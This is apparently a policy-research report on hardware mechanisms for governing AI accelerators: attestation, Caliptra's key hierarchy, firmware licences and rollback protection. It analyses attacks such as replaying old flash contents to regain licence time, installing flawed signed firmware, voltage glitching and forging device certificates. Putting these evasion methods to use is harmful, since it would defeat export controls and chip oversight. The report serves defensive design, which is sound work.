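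Designs differ in how they store a public key on the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes hardwiring the licence key into the circuit, because writing it into fuses after manufacture leaves room for accidental or deliberate misconfiguration. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, also stores the public keys for its first firmware stage in read-only memory. *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's open root of trust for data-centre chips, stores fingerprints of firmware keys in fuses, and the chip can stop accepting one key and move to the next. Hardwiring leaves less to tamper with, but if someone steals the matching private key, the manufacturer cannot change which key existing chips accept.

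The main licence check in *Embedded Off-Switches* keeps no secret on the chip, but its random nonce does not identify the chip that generated it. An owner with 100 approved chips could submit nonces from 100 smuggled ones instead, and the issuer would not notice. An alternative version in the paper builds each nonce from a permanent block number and a counter. If the issuer knew which block numbers belonged to approved chips, it could refuse the rest. Otherwise, each request would need a signed identity, which requires a secret key on the chip.

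An attacker can also misuse a private key without reading it. Caliptra can sign messages for other firmware on the same chip, a service that CHIPS Alliance calls a "signing oracle". Anyone who takes over that running firmware may be able to get a false statement signed, even though the key never leaves its vault. A perimeter that protects reports must therefore cover both the key and the code allowed to request signatures.

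### One attestation, from nonce to verdict

A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines how a verifier checks the company's Hopper GPUs. The "measurements" are fingerprints of code and settings.

| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier generates a nonce and sends it through the host's driver | A signed reply that contains it is newer than the request | Whether the request reached the intended accelerator |
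| A management processor on the accelerator returns signed measurements | Nothing until the verifier checks the signature | Everything the later steps address |
| The verifier follows the device's certificate up to the manufacturer's root key | The manufacturer vouched for the device's public key | Whether anyone has since copied the private key |
| The verifier asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain | The manufacturer has not withdrawn its approval | Thefts that nobody has noticed |
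| The verifier checks the signature on the measurements and nonce | The device's private key signed them | Where the key is, and who controls the code that requested the signature |
| The verifier compares the measurements with approved values | The reported firmware and settings are on the approved list | Flaws in the approved code, and changes since the device measured it |

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for a lower-level key, which may sign a certificate for another key, and the last key in this chain signs the device's certificate. This lets the manufacturer keep the root key offline and use it rarely.

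The verifier checks for revoked certificates by querying a status server that the manufacturer runs. The results in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include each certificate's expiry date, its revocation status and the reason for any revocation. They also record whether the server's answer contained the right nonce, which rules out an answer from before a revocation.

The approved values come from the manufacturer too. An IETF wiki page describes an Nvidia service that supplies reference values for GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how Nvidia signs these values, for some of its networking hardware, with a separate chain of keys that has its own root. An attacker who stole only the firmware-signing key could run altered firmware, but its fingerprint would not be on the approved list. Stealing only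 the reference-list key could let the attacker add the fingerprint, but the chip would not start the firmware without a valid signature. An attacker would therefore need both keys to get altered firmware running and approved, provided that something outside the attacker's control measures the firmware.

A verifier run by another company may still depend on Nvidia. Intel's verification service checks the host processor's evidence but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Intel warns that its service will return no result if Nvidia's is unavailable, and that the nonce may expire during a long delay. A failed attestation is therefore weak evidence of cheating. A regulator that doesn't want to depend on Nvidia's servers would need its own verifier and copy of the reference values, though those values would still come from Nvidia.

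The host carries the messages, so a dishonest host could forward a request to a different, genuine accelerator. The reply would then contain that other device's certificate, and the verifier would notice only if it knew which device to expect. Attestation therefore needs a register of devices. Even with a register, a successful result doesn't show how many other accelerators the owner has.

### How Caliptra builds an identity

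Caliptra follows DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme that derives a device's keys from a secret and from the firmware the device has started. The fuses hold the secret in scrambled form. At each cold start, the hardware unscrambles it with a key built into the chip design, uses it to derive further secrets, and immediately clears it, without ever exposing it to firmware.

In simplified form, if *u* is the unscrambled secret, *e* is a random value that the first owner may add, *H* computes a fingerprint and Mix is a one-way function, the chip computes

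*s*₁ = Mix(*u*, *e*)

*s*₂ = Mix(*s*₁, *H*(first firmware), security settings)

*s*₃ = Mix(*s*₂, *H*(runtime firmware))

The device derives a private and a public key from each of these secrets. A factory identity key, which depends only on *u*, signs the certificate for the first of these keys, and each key then signs the certificate for the next. The manufacturer certifies the factory key while the chip is on the production line. The final certificates contain the fingerprints of the firmware, so a verifier can see which code was running when the device derived each key.

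Changing a single bit of firmware produces a completely different key, so a firmware update can replace a stolen secret. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the runtime firmware and steals *s*₃. The manufacturer's corrected version has a different fingerprint, so it receives a new secret. The attacker cannot compute this secret from *s*₃, because the first firmware never gave *s*₂ to the runtime firmware. However, no update can replace *u* if it is stolen, and CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that the factory identity is not renewable.

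Caliptra also makes engineering access detectable. When someone unlocks a production chip for debugging, the hardware clears its key store and replaces the device secret with a publicly known debug value. The chip can still run, but it can't prove that it is the device the manufacturer certified.

The specification has important limits:

- It excludes attacks that open the package or remove layers of the chip.
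- It leaves operational security during manufacturing to the manufacturer, even though someone who copied *u* at the factory could impersonate the chip for life.
- It does not cover the physical layout of the circuits, or testing after manufacture.
- It covers attacks through power, timing and radiation from outside the package, but the countermeasures to some of them are strong recommendations.

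These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud company that owns its machines and guards the building, but a government that exports chips to a hostile owner needs the protection they leave out. The specification is also somewhat inconsistent, since it lists an expert reading the fuses invasively as a threat and recommends shielding them, which would be unnecessary if attackers never opened the chip package.

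Caliptra depends on the rest of the chip for part of its evidence. In its "passive" mode, other start-up code on the chip measures the accelerator's firmware and passes the fingerprints to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. CHIPS Alliance lists two ways to corrupt this evidence, altering the fingerprints in transit and having the chip send false ones, but leaves the space for a mitigation blank for both. A newer "subsystem" mode gives Caliptra control of more of the start-up process. In either mode, if a designer encloses only the Caliptra block, Caliptra could still sign a false measurement.

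The root of trust belongs on the die. CHIPS Alliance notes that physical attackers with reasonable skill can bypass the checks of a root of trust housed in a separate chip on the board, and considers one inside the main chip much harder to defeat. The die has room for it. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, puts the whole subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. Assuming four transistors per gate and excluding memory, that would be about 0.008% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

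### An owner who is also the attacker

Caliptra and OpenTitan both give a chip's owner considerable power, which suits their usual customers. The random value *e* protects a buyer against a thief who copied *u* before delivery. The buyer adds *e* when the chip arrives, registers the resulting key and afterwards trusts only that key, which the thief can't derive. OpenTitan goes further and lets a new owner install its own identity, run its own signed code and choose the keys that attestation relies on.

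The owner may be the one trying to cheat, so a regulator cannot trust a certificate from the owner's own authority. The regulator has to rely on the identity that the manufacturer certified, or send someone to watch the owner add *e* and register the new key on the spot. OpenTitan keeps a "Creator Identity" fixed for the life of the silicon, so a regulator would still be able to check that identity after a change of owner.

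The industry is working to make owner-controlled identities easier to set up. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an October summit included a talk by Google and AMD engineers on a standard way for data-centre operators and their tenants to install their own certificates, independent of the manufacturer's. The method would tie each new key to the device's existing identity and measured state. A regulator could in principle enrol keys the same way, but the standard would have to stop the owner from removing them.

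### Which accelerators use an open root of trust

It is hard to name an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. CHIPS Alliance (2025) calls it a "committed intercept", meaning a planned inclusion, for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products. Those categories could include accelerators, but the document names none. In *Caliptra 2.1*, Microsoft's Bryankel (2025) reports "broad adoption" but doesn't name an accelerator either. Axiado does name a product that contains Caliptra, but that chip controls and secures servers and does not run AI workloads.

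Current accelerators have some kind of root of trust. AMD advertises secure boot and DICE identity for its MI350 series. For the newer MI455X, AMD describes a root of trust in the silicon that supports SPDM, an industry protocol for exchanging certificates and measurements. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists hardware-based attestation for its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. AMD and NVIDIA helped create Caliptra, but a chip can have these features without using it.

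An open design like Caliptra matters to a regulator because outsiders can inspect it. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine an early version, and the findings appear in *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023). The project also publishes its circuit design, firmware and test results. Nvidia's design is much harder to judge. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct it from scattered sources and experiments, and fills some remaining gaps with what it calls "well-reasoned speculations". Even when a design is published, someone would have to open and image a sample of finished chips to check that they match it, as *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends for its own design.

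### One stolen device key

An attacker who extracts one device's attestation key can sign any report, but only as that device. To impersonate 10,000 accelerators, the attacker must extract 10,000 keys. If each extraction costs $5,000 (an invented figure), the total is $50 million.

A verifier can sometimes detect that a key exists in two places. Suppose servers in Singapore and Frankfurt, about 10,000 kilometres apart, ping the same device identity at the same moment to check its location, and both receive a valid reply within 4 milliseconds. A reply that fast must come from within 600 kilometres of the server, so there must be at least two copies of the key. Usage reports can also reveal a copy. If one report gives a total of 8 × 10²⁰ operations and a later one gives 5 × 10²⁰, either someone has reset the counter or two devices are using the same identity.

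Looking for duplicate replies won't reveal a stolen key if only one copy ever replies. A smuggler could extract a chip's key, leave the key on a computer in Malaysia to answer pings, and send the chip to China, where it would never contact the verifier. The records would show one device in one permitted place. An inspector who visited and asked to see the chip would discover the fraud.

Caliptra can help a manufacturer catch duplicate device secrets that arise in the factory. CHIPS Alliance asks manufacturers to consider whether their equipment could put the same secret into several devices. It also has them compute the serial number of each device's factory certificate from the device's public key. Two chips with the same secret would have the same public key and therefore the same serial number, so the manufacturer could find them by searching its records for repeated serial numbers.

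An attacker on the production line might instead replace the chip's certificate request with their own. The manufacturer would then certify a key that the attacker held outside any chip. CHIPS Alliance admits that Caliptra 1.0 alone could not prevent this, and version 2.0 adds integrity protection for the request.

### Keys that many devices share

If many devices share a key, an attacker needs to steal it only once. In the formula for the cost per unlocked chip, this theft adds only to *F*, the one-off cost spread over every chip, whereas extracting individual keys adds to *c*, the cost of the work on each chip.

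The key that unscrambles Caliptra's fuses is an intermediate case, because it is part of the design and shared by a whole class of chips. An attacker who extracts it from one chip still can't impersonate the others, since each has a different fused value. The minimal cut set for impersonating a particular chip by this route contains the class key and that chip's fuses. Once the attacker has the class key, only the fuses protect each chip's identity, so they need the same shielding as if they held the secret unscrambled.

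The manufacturer's certificate key is far more dangerous. Someone who stole it could invent a device, generate its keys on a laptop and certify them. Every step of attestation would then succeed without a real accelerator. A company that had sold chips to a smuggler could use such certificates to present invented devices in their place.

Revoking the stolen key would stop the forgeries, but if that key had also certified a million genuine accelerators, they would all fail attestation too. The same key signed the real and forged certificates, so the verifier could not use them to tell genuine devices from invented ones. If the accelerators' licences depended on attestation, they would eventually stop working.

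A list of genuine devices solves much of this problem. CHIPS Alliance recommends that owners keep a list of approved certificates for the identities they register, because Caliptra has no general service for revoking individual certificates. A regulator could receive the fingerprint of each device's public key from the factory and accept only devices on its list. The fingerprints for a million devices would take up 48 megabytes, at 48 bytes each. A thief with the certificate key would also have to get an entry onto the regulator's list. The regulator needs a list anyway if it wants to know how many accelerators exist.

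### Physically unclonable functions

Fuses hold the same pattern whether the power is on or off, so an expert with a microscope may be able to read a secret stored in them. To avoid this, a designer can use a physically unclonable function (PUF) inside the die instead of in an enclosure wall. One common type uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The chip turns the pattern into a key at start-up, and no permanent copy exists.

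The pattern differs slightly each time the chip starts. If a key used 256 cells and each had a 5% chance of giving the wrong value, all 256 would be right only about once in 500,000 starts. The chip therefore needs error correction, which uses extra data stored at the factory to recover the same key from a noisy pattern. This data must not reveal too much about the key, and the correction must keep working as the chip ages and its temperature changes. An accelerator that cannot recover its key after three years of heavy use looks to the verifier like one that has been tampered with.

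A physical unclonable function (PUF) protects the secret mainly while the power is off. After the chip recovers the key, it holds the key in ordinary circuits, where an attacker can try to read it or infer it from the chip's power use. An attacker who controls the firmware that requests signatures can get them from a PUF key as easily as from a fused one. Anyone who obtains the key can also copy it, because "unclonable" describes only the physical pattern that the key is derived from.

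Some designs use the pattern directly as a secret shared with the issuer. *Embedded Off-Switches* mentions this option for a security block without cryptography, but its worked example uses fuses. The issuer knows 10,000 secret bits in the block, and each licence must reveal 50 of them that the block chooses at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper knows at most half the bits and needs about 2²⁵ guesses to forge the next licence, which takes roughly a year at one guess per second. With either fuses or a PUF, licences gradually expose the secret, and the issuer must keep a second copy in its database, where no enclosure around the chip can protect it.

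### Keys held by the manufacturer and the regulator

The certificate, firmware, reference-list and licence keys are outside any enclosure at the accelerator's site. They need separate security perimeters at the premises of the organisations that hold them, and these organisations may have little in common with the data centre.

Manufacturers and regulators can keep such keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key but do not release it. HSMs range from plug-in cards to rack-mounted machines. Kelly describes one that Microsoft designed to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and put into all its new Azure servers in 2025. Under Caliptra's specification, the manufacturer's certificate key is expected to be in an HSM connected to the production line.

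An HSM prevents a thief from extracting the key, but it will still sign false certificates for anyone who controls the computer that sends it requests. A limit on signatures and a log that its operators cannot alter help contain the damage. Comparing the log with production records could reveal, for example, that a production line requested 6,000 certificates on a day when it made 5,000 chips.

Splitting the signing authority protects against dishonest insiders as well as thieves. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign. If any *m* of *n* holders can issue a licence, an attacker must compromise *m* of them, and the issuer loses the ability to sign only when *n* − *m* + 1 holders lose their keys. Losing that ability is a serious risk because, according to the paper, losing every licence key would permanently disable the chips. The table assumes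 five holders and uses invented probabilities for each, a 5% chance per year of theft and a separate 5% chance of loss.

| Holders who must sign | Chance that a thief can forge licences | Chance that nobody can issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Three of five is a sensible compromise, but the calculation assumes that thefts are independent. If all five holders buy the same HSM and it has a flaw, an attacker may be able to use one method to steal every key. The holders should use different equipment and answer to different managers, or different governments under a treaty. A quorum also protects the accelerator's owner, because no single official can issue a rule that disables the accelerator. The chip should check the separate signatures itself. If it checks only one signature, made by a single HSM after counting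 votes, whoever breaks into that HSM can ignore the votes.

People can carefully approve each signature only if signatures are rare. A manufacturer might sign firmware a few times a year, and five people could meet to do it. *Embedded Off-Switches* assumes two licences per security block per day. For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the issuer would have to make about 23,000 signatures every second. Software would have to approve them, and each holder's signing system would need a permanent network connection. Issuing one licence per chip per month would reduce the rate to about one signature every 2.6 seconds. Longer licences make the signing keys easier to protect, but they let a diverted chip run longer before it stops.

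The same paper recommends different licence keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only one batch. With batches of 10,000, a fleet of a million would need 100 keys. The benefit disappears if all 100 are in the same HSM. Separate keys are also hard to combine with hardwired public keys, which the paper favours. The factory prints hardwired values from a mask, so every chip made with that mask trusts the same key, and a new key requires at least one new mask. The manufacturer could build in several keys and select one with a fuse, but this would require some of the post-manufacture configuration that hardwiring is meant to avoid.

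Recovery from a key theft depends on whether the verifier or the accelerator has to reject the stolen key. If the key belongs to a device, the manufacturer can revoke the device's certificate, and the verifier then stops accepting it whether or not the owner cooperates. A stolen licence or firmware key keeps working on each accelerator until an update makes the accelerator reject it, and an owner who holds the stolen key can decline to install that update.

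## Checking the firmware, its flash memory and the stored licence state

Protecting the firmware-signing key achieves little if an owner can make the accelerator run unsigned code, or can restore an old record of how much of a licence it has used. Both the code and the record may be stored in the firmware flash, which the owner can read and usually rewrite.

### From read-only code to the licence check

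In a design with its root of trust on the die, secure boot starts with read-only code that checks the signature and version number of the first piece of firmware. That piece then checks the next, and so on. The last piece includes the licence check, and the arithmetic circuits start work only after the licence check succeeds.

The die must copy each piece of firmware from the flash into its own memory, check that copy, and run it. If it checked the firmware in the flash and then read it again to run it, an attacker who controls the flash chip could supply different code the second time.

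The chain of checks may be long, because an accelerator has many small processors with their own firmware. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU has between 10 and 40 of them. One, the GPU System Processor, communicates with the driver and can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. A licence check there could stop the chip without sending any signal across the circuit board. But a flaw in that processor's firmware would also give an attacker access to everything the check depends on. Petrie and Aarne add that the security logic on these processors appears to have been formally verified, which means proving mathematically that code matches its specification.

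### What control of the flash gives an attacker

Suppose an attacker can write anything to the flash but controls nothing else.

| What the attacker writes | What happens at the next start |
|---|---|
| Altered firmware | The signature check fails and the accelerator does not start |
| A signed version older than *v*min | The version check fails and the accelerator does not start |
| Random data | The accelerator does not start |
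| A signed version at or above *v*min | The accelerator starts and applies that version's rules |

An attacker who controls the flash alone can therefore normally only cause denial of service. This doesn't help an owner who wants more computation, but a saboteur could use it to shut down somebody else's data centre.

To escape the rules, the attacker needs something more. Let *W* be the ability to write to the flash, *K* the firmware-signing key, *R* the root of trust that does the checking, *V* the stored minimum version, and *N* a usable flaw in the firmware that the chip is already running. Then

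rules bypassed = (*W* and *K*) or (*W* and *R*) or (*W* and *V*) or *N*

*V* is enough in the third case if the manufacturer introduced licensing through an update, because every earlier version has a valid signature and no licence check.

Although *W* appears in three of the four minimal cut sets, it is better to put *R* and *V* on the die and assume that the attacker has *W* than to enclose the flash. An enclosure would block someone with a tool on the board, but it would leave open the ordinary firmware update route, which the accelerator needs and which writes to the same flash, often through the BMC.

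*R* can still fail under physical attack. Petrie and Aarne note that a well-timed disturbance of the supply voltage can make an unprotected chip accept firmware it should reject. A common defence is to repeat important checks and compare the results.

### Licensing by firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes putting the operating licence entirely in firmware. This is a minimal version of the offline licensing that CNAS and RAND described in January 2024. Manufacturers could send the design to chips already in use and later move to sturdier hardware without changing the licences or the approval process.

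The design requires three features in the hardware:

- firmware verification, so that the chip refuses firmware without the licence check
- rollback protection, so that the owner cannot return to a version from before licensing
- secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and resists changes by the owner, to hold the chip's identity and a record of used licences

Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains a limit on clock cycles, the identity of one chip and the licence's own number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that times the chip's circuits. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or just under six days at 2 billion cycles per second. Petrie chose cycles because they closely track running time and every AI chip can count them. A chip probably has several clocks, so the firmware could compare their counts to detect tampering.

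After secure boot, the chip follows these steps:

1. It looks in its non-volatile memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, it reports an error, asks for more licences and refuses to compute.
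4. If a licence passes, it records the number as used and then adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down with every cycle. At zero, the chip stops and returns to step 1.

The order of the two actions in step 4 matters. If the power fails between them, the owner loses a licence. If the order were reversed, the same failure would leave the owner with the allowance and a licence that still looked unused.

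To renew a licence, the owner collects the chips' identities and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. If the regulator approves the owner, it signs new licences, which the manufacturer could distribute from its existing servers. The chips need no internet connection, because someone can carry the files to them.

Petrie's design stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. If someone steals the matching private key, a firmware update can replace the public key, which would be impossible if the public key were hardwired. But anyone who can sign firmware can also choose who issues licences.

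### Restarts and spare fuses

Petrie's meter loses its stored value when the power goes off, so the owner loses the rest of the current licence at every restart. With 30-day licences, a restart at a random moment wastes 15 days' allowance on average. The regulator would have to issue spare licences to keep honest owners' chips running, and an owner can stockpile them. Twelve unused 30-day licences would keep a diverted chip working for 360 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

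Each restart also uses up some of the secure memory. Petrie prefers to record used licences in spare fuses, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence takes one of 100 spare fuses, an accelerator running continuously for four years needs licences that last about 15 days. But an accelerator that restarts every week will use all 100 fuses in less than two years, however long its licences last, and then can't record another. To avoid this, the design would need more fuses or a meter that keeps its count through a restart.

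Petrie offers an alternative for chips without suitable memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a nonce. The regulator signs the request, and the chip runs for a set number of operations before making another. This means the chip does not need to store a record of which licences it has used. However, the regulator must respond after every restart, and a delayed response could stop a data centre.

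### The physical weakness and the timetable

Petrie says the system is "susceptible to physical hardware attacks" unless the manufacturer also changes the hardware, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is plausible for attacks on the die. It is much less plausible for attacks on records in ordinary flash, which Petrie acknowledges is easy to rewrite.

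Petrie infers that Nvidia's H100 already has the three required features because the product brief for one version, the H100 NVL, describes secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. The brief says that a "CEC device" checks the GPU's firmware before allowing the GPU to start, which suggests that the device is separate from the GPU. If so, the perimeter must also cover the device and the connection that carries its decision, unless the GPU die repeats the check. It is unclear how much secure memory the H100 has left for licence records.

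Petrie estimates three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and at least a year until deployment. Chips already sold are harder to deal with because their owners must agree to install firmware that restricts them. Governments could compel the update where they have jurisdiction. Elsewhere, Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would matter much to someone who bought smuggled chips and expects no support from the manufacturer.

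### What followed the proposal

More than two years later, no manufacturer is known to have adopted the design, but researchers have continued to develop the idea. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adopts Petrie's licence format and identifies a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. This shows that licensing can work technically when the customer wants a paid feature, but it is weak evidence that a licence would hold against a customer who would spend millions of dollars to remove it.

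*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends licensing through firmware, and chips that deactivate or limit themselves in unauthorised places. It presents these features as a way to supplement export controls by reducing the expected number of working smuggled chips, and does not claim perfect security. By that standard, a mechanism that some attackers can defeat may still be worth having.

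In 2025, Petrie and Aarne again described firmware as one of the quickest ways to add rules to accelerators. They noted that several companies make the components on an accelerator board, so a project might not always need the main chip designer's help. But they worried that outsiders would find it harder to audit firmware on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor.

### Four things the chip must remember

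A licence check depends on up to four stored values, and an attacker who can change one may not need to touch the code.

| Stored value | Where a designer might keep it | If someone resets it | If it stops advancing | If someone restores an old copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum firmware version | Fuses on the die | Firmware from before licensing will run | Flawed versions stay usable after a fix | Versions blocked since the copy will run |
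| Used-licence record | Fuses, or external flash | Every old licence works again | The latest licence works after each restart | Licences used since the copy work again |
| Usage counter | Memory on the die, or external flash | The full allowance returns | The licence never runs out | Usage since the copy disappears |
| Clock | A battery-powered circuit on the die or board | Expired licences become valid | Licences never expire | Expired licences become valid |

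Storing the minimum firmware version in fuses prevents resets, but the owner can still keep the minimum from rising by declining the update that raises it. Petrie therefore wants the attestation to include the stored minimum. The running version alone is not enough, because a chip running version 9 today may still accept version 4 tomorrow.

The usage counter is harder to store because it changes constantly. Common types of flash memory wear out after roughly 100,000 rewrites. A counter saved to the same place every second would reach that limit in 28 hours, whereas hourly saves would use about 35,000 rewrites in four years.

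If the chip saves its count only once an hour, the owner could keep the count from rising by cutting the power before each save. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes two remedies. A capacitor can supply enough power to save the current count when the electricity fails, or the chip can round the count up at each start. If it adds a full hour each time, the owner can't gain from a power cut and loses at most an hour.

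Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could leave a chip idle to save up cycles and use them later, perhaps after leaving an agreement. A counter cannot prevent this, but a chip with a trustworthy clock can limit such stockpiling by refusing a licence after a certain date, even if the owner has not used it. The clock must keep running without mains power, though, and attackers may try to slow it by changing its temperature or power supply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* proposes correcting for such changes and possibly deleting the chip's keys if the sensors detect something abnormal.

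Two simple rules would limit the damage from a bad clock. The chip could treat its licence as expired whenever the clock loses power, and it could reject any time earlier than the issue date of the newest licence it has used, which requires a secure record of that date. A clock that has not been tampered with should cause few disputes, since an error of 20 parts per million adds up to 52 seconds in 30 days.

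### A 30-day licence in two places

For example, licence number 7 might allow 30 days of continuous running, or about 5.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles at 2 billion cycles per second. The owner copies the external memory after one day and writes the copy back after 29 days. The first design keeps the counter and the used-licence record on the die, and both survive a loss of power, while the second keeps them in the external memory.

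| Time | Allowance left, counter on the die | Allowance left, counter in external memory |
|---|---|---|
| Start of licence 7 | 30 days | 30 days |
| After 1 day, when the owner makes the copy | 29 days | 29 days |
| After 29 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Just after the owner restores the copy | 1 day | 29 days |
| After 30 days | None, so the chip stops | 28 days |

Restoring the copy gains the owner nothing if the counter is on the die, because the die has already recorded number 7 as used. If the counter is in the external memory, restoring the copy gains the owner 28 days, and the owner can repeat this for as long as the chip lasts. The external memory is then a minimal cut set by itself, even though the signature check, the licence and the firmware all work correctly.

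Petrie explains that signing the external record does not help, because the old record was genuine when the chip signed it. Encryption does not help either, because the owner can copy the record without reading it.

The chip needs a way to detect an old record, such as a small counter on the die. Each time the chip saves the record, it adds one to the counter and includes the new value in the signed record. At start-up it accepts only a record with the current value, so it rejects the copy from day 1. Petrie and Aarne ask for this kind of arrangement in their guarantee processor, with a secure memory that detects changes to a less trusted one.

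Spare fuses cannot support this scheme if the chip saves its usage every hour, because a single 30-day licence would need 720 of them. The dies of leading accelerators generally have no rewritable memory that survives a loss of power. A designer therefore has to choose among imperfect options:

- Keep the meter in ordinary memory on the die, as Petrie does, and accept that each restart wastes allowance and a fuse.
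- Put a flash chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and filter its power supply, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests.
- Use a storage chip with its own one-way counter, of the kind found in many phones, which proves its replies are fresh with a key it shares with the die.
- Power a small memory on the die from a battery, and protect the battery.

Only the first option keeps the licence state entirely on the die without a battery. With the third option, the owner can still read and copy the storage chip's ordinary contents, but the perimeter must protect the shared key at both ends.

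### Flaws in validly signed firmware

Validly signed firmware can still contain flaws. An attacker who finds one in the licence check, or in other firmware with access to the check, may be able to exploit it through ordinary commands from the host, on every chip that runs the same version. This is *N* in the earlier expression, a minimal cut set that doesn't require the attacker to have a signing key, access the flash or open the server.

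Rollback protection also fails to block a flawed release that is newer than the chip's stored minimum version. Suppose a chip runs version 5 and its stored minimum is also 5. The manufacturer releases version 6, discovers a serious flaw in it and issues version 7. The owner can still install version 6 on purpose, because its signature is valid and its number is above the minimum. Petrie warns that such a release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out. A chip rejects version 6 only once its stored minimum has risen to 7.

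Nvidia's 2021 cryptocurrency-mining limiter shows how a manufacturer can undermine its own restriction. Nvidia designed it to roughly halve the speed at which a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, could mine Ethereum. Within weeks, the company reportedly released a test driver that lifted the limit on some systems by mistake, then withdrew it, which would not have erased copies people had already downloaded. Petrie's licence check is simpler than the limiter because it doesn't have to distinguish mining from other work, but a mistaken release with a valid signature would cause the same problem.

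Petrie recommends thorough testing of every release, attacks by independent researchers and rewards for people who report flaws privately. Independent testing matters because a manufacturer may prefer to save money and avoid disrupting its customers. One proposed incentive is to relax export controls on the chips if nobody finds a significant flaw. That could backfire if researchers hide or sell what they find, because the lack of reports would make the chips look secure.

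### How forced updates respond

Petrie and Aarne would enforce compulsory updates, which CNAS also proposed, by having each new licence specify a minimum firmware version. An owner could put off an update only until the existing licence expires, so a three-month licence allows a delay of up to three months.

Spare licences lengthen the delay, because those issued before the correction still specify the old minimum. For an accelerator that runs continuously,

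longest exposure after discovery = *f* + *L*(1 + *s*)

where *f* is the time needed to release the correction, *L* the length of a licence and *s* the number of spares. If the correction takes 20 days and the owner has just started a 30-day licence, the exposure is 50 days without spares and 110 days with two. An owner who leaves the chip idle can make it longer still, unless the licences also have expiry dates.

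Short licences reduce the exposure but require more frequent deliveries, which is inconvenient for data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. This would let licences enter automatically without creating a way for model weights to leave.

Forced updates depend on a working check, so it would help to keep the check in a small, separate block with its own firmware. A flaw elsewhere would then not automatically give an attacker control of the check.

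Protecting owners from excessive restrictions can also make flaws harder to fix. Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback version of the rules that no later update could revoke, under which the accelerator would always run at reduced speed. This would assure buyers that a regulator could never disable their chips completely. But if the fallback had a flaw, the manufacturer couldn't fix it without the owner's cooperation.

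### Firmware licences against a state

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that firmware-based licences on current chips are "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". They assume such a state has physical access to the chips and might spend billions of dollars evading the rules. They agree with Petrie that the H100 appears to have rollback protection, but think the existing protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be necessary.

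The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Petrie claims only that firmware could make workarounds unreliable or very expensive, and mostly considers attackers who need thousands of chips at low cost. However, Petrie's stated purpose is to support US export controls, and a buyer in China might have state support, so Scher and Thiergart's warning applies to an important part of the problem Petrie set out to solve.

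Scher and Thiergart suggest adding tamper-evident measures such as security cameras, which inspectors would probably install and point at the chips. Cameras could show someone opening a server to replace a flash chip or restore its contents. Like other site monitoring, they would not cover smuggled chips. They would also miss an attack through a firmware flaw, because an operator sending commands to exploit it looks the same on camera as one starting an ordinary job.

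## Checking the die and the memory in its package

The licence check in an accelerator's firmware only produces a decision. That decision has to reach circuits that can stop the computation, and those circuits must work correctly even though the owner controls the chip's power, clock and cooling.

### Measuring, deciding and enforcing on the die

The die already contains circuits that could carry out most of a rule.

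| Step | Circuits on the die | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Performance counters | Counting operations, memory accesses and link traffic | Firmware can access them |
| Decide | Management processors | Checking the licence and comparing the count with the limit | A flaw in their other firmware may reach the check |
| Enforce | Clock and power control | Slowing or stopping the arithmetic circuits | One control may govern the whole chip |
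| Enforce | Gates on the data path | Refusing to move data in, out or across the chip | Work can continue on any route without a gate |

Clock control is probably the simplest way to enforce a licence. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A month's work would then take more than eight years, but the owner could still start the chip and load a new licence.

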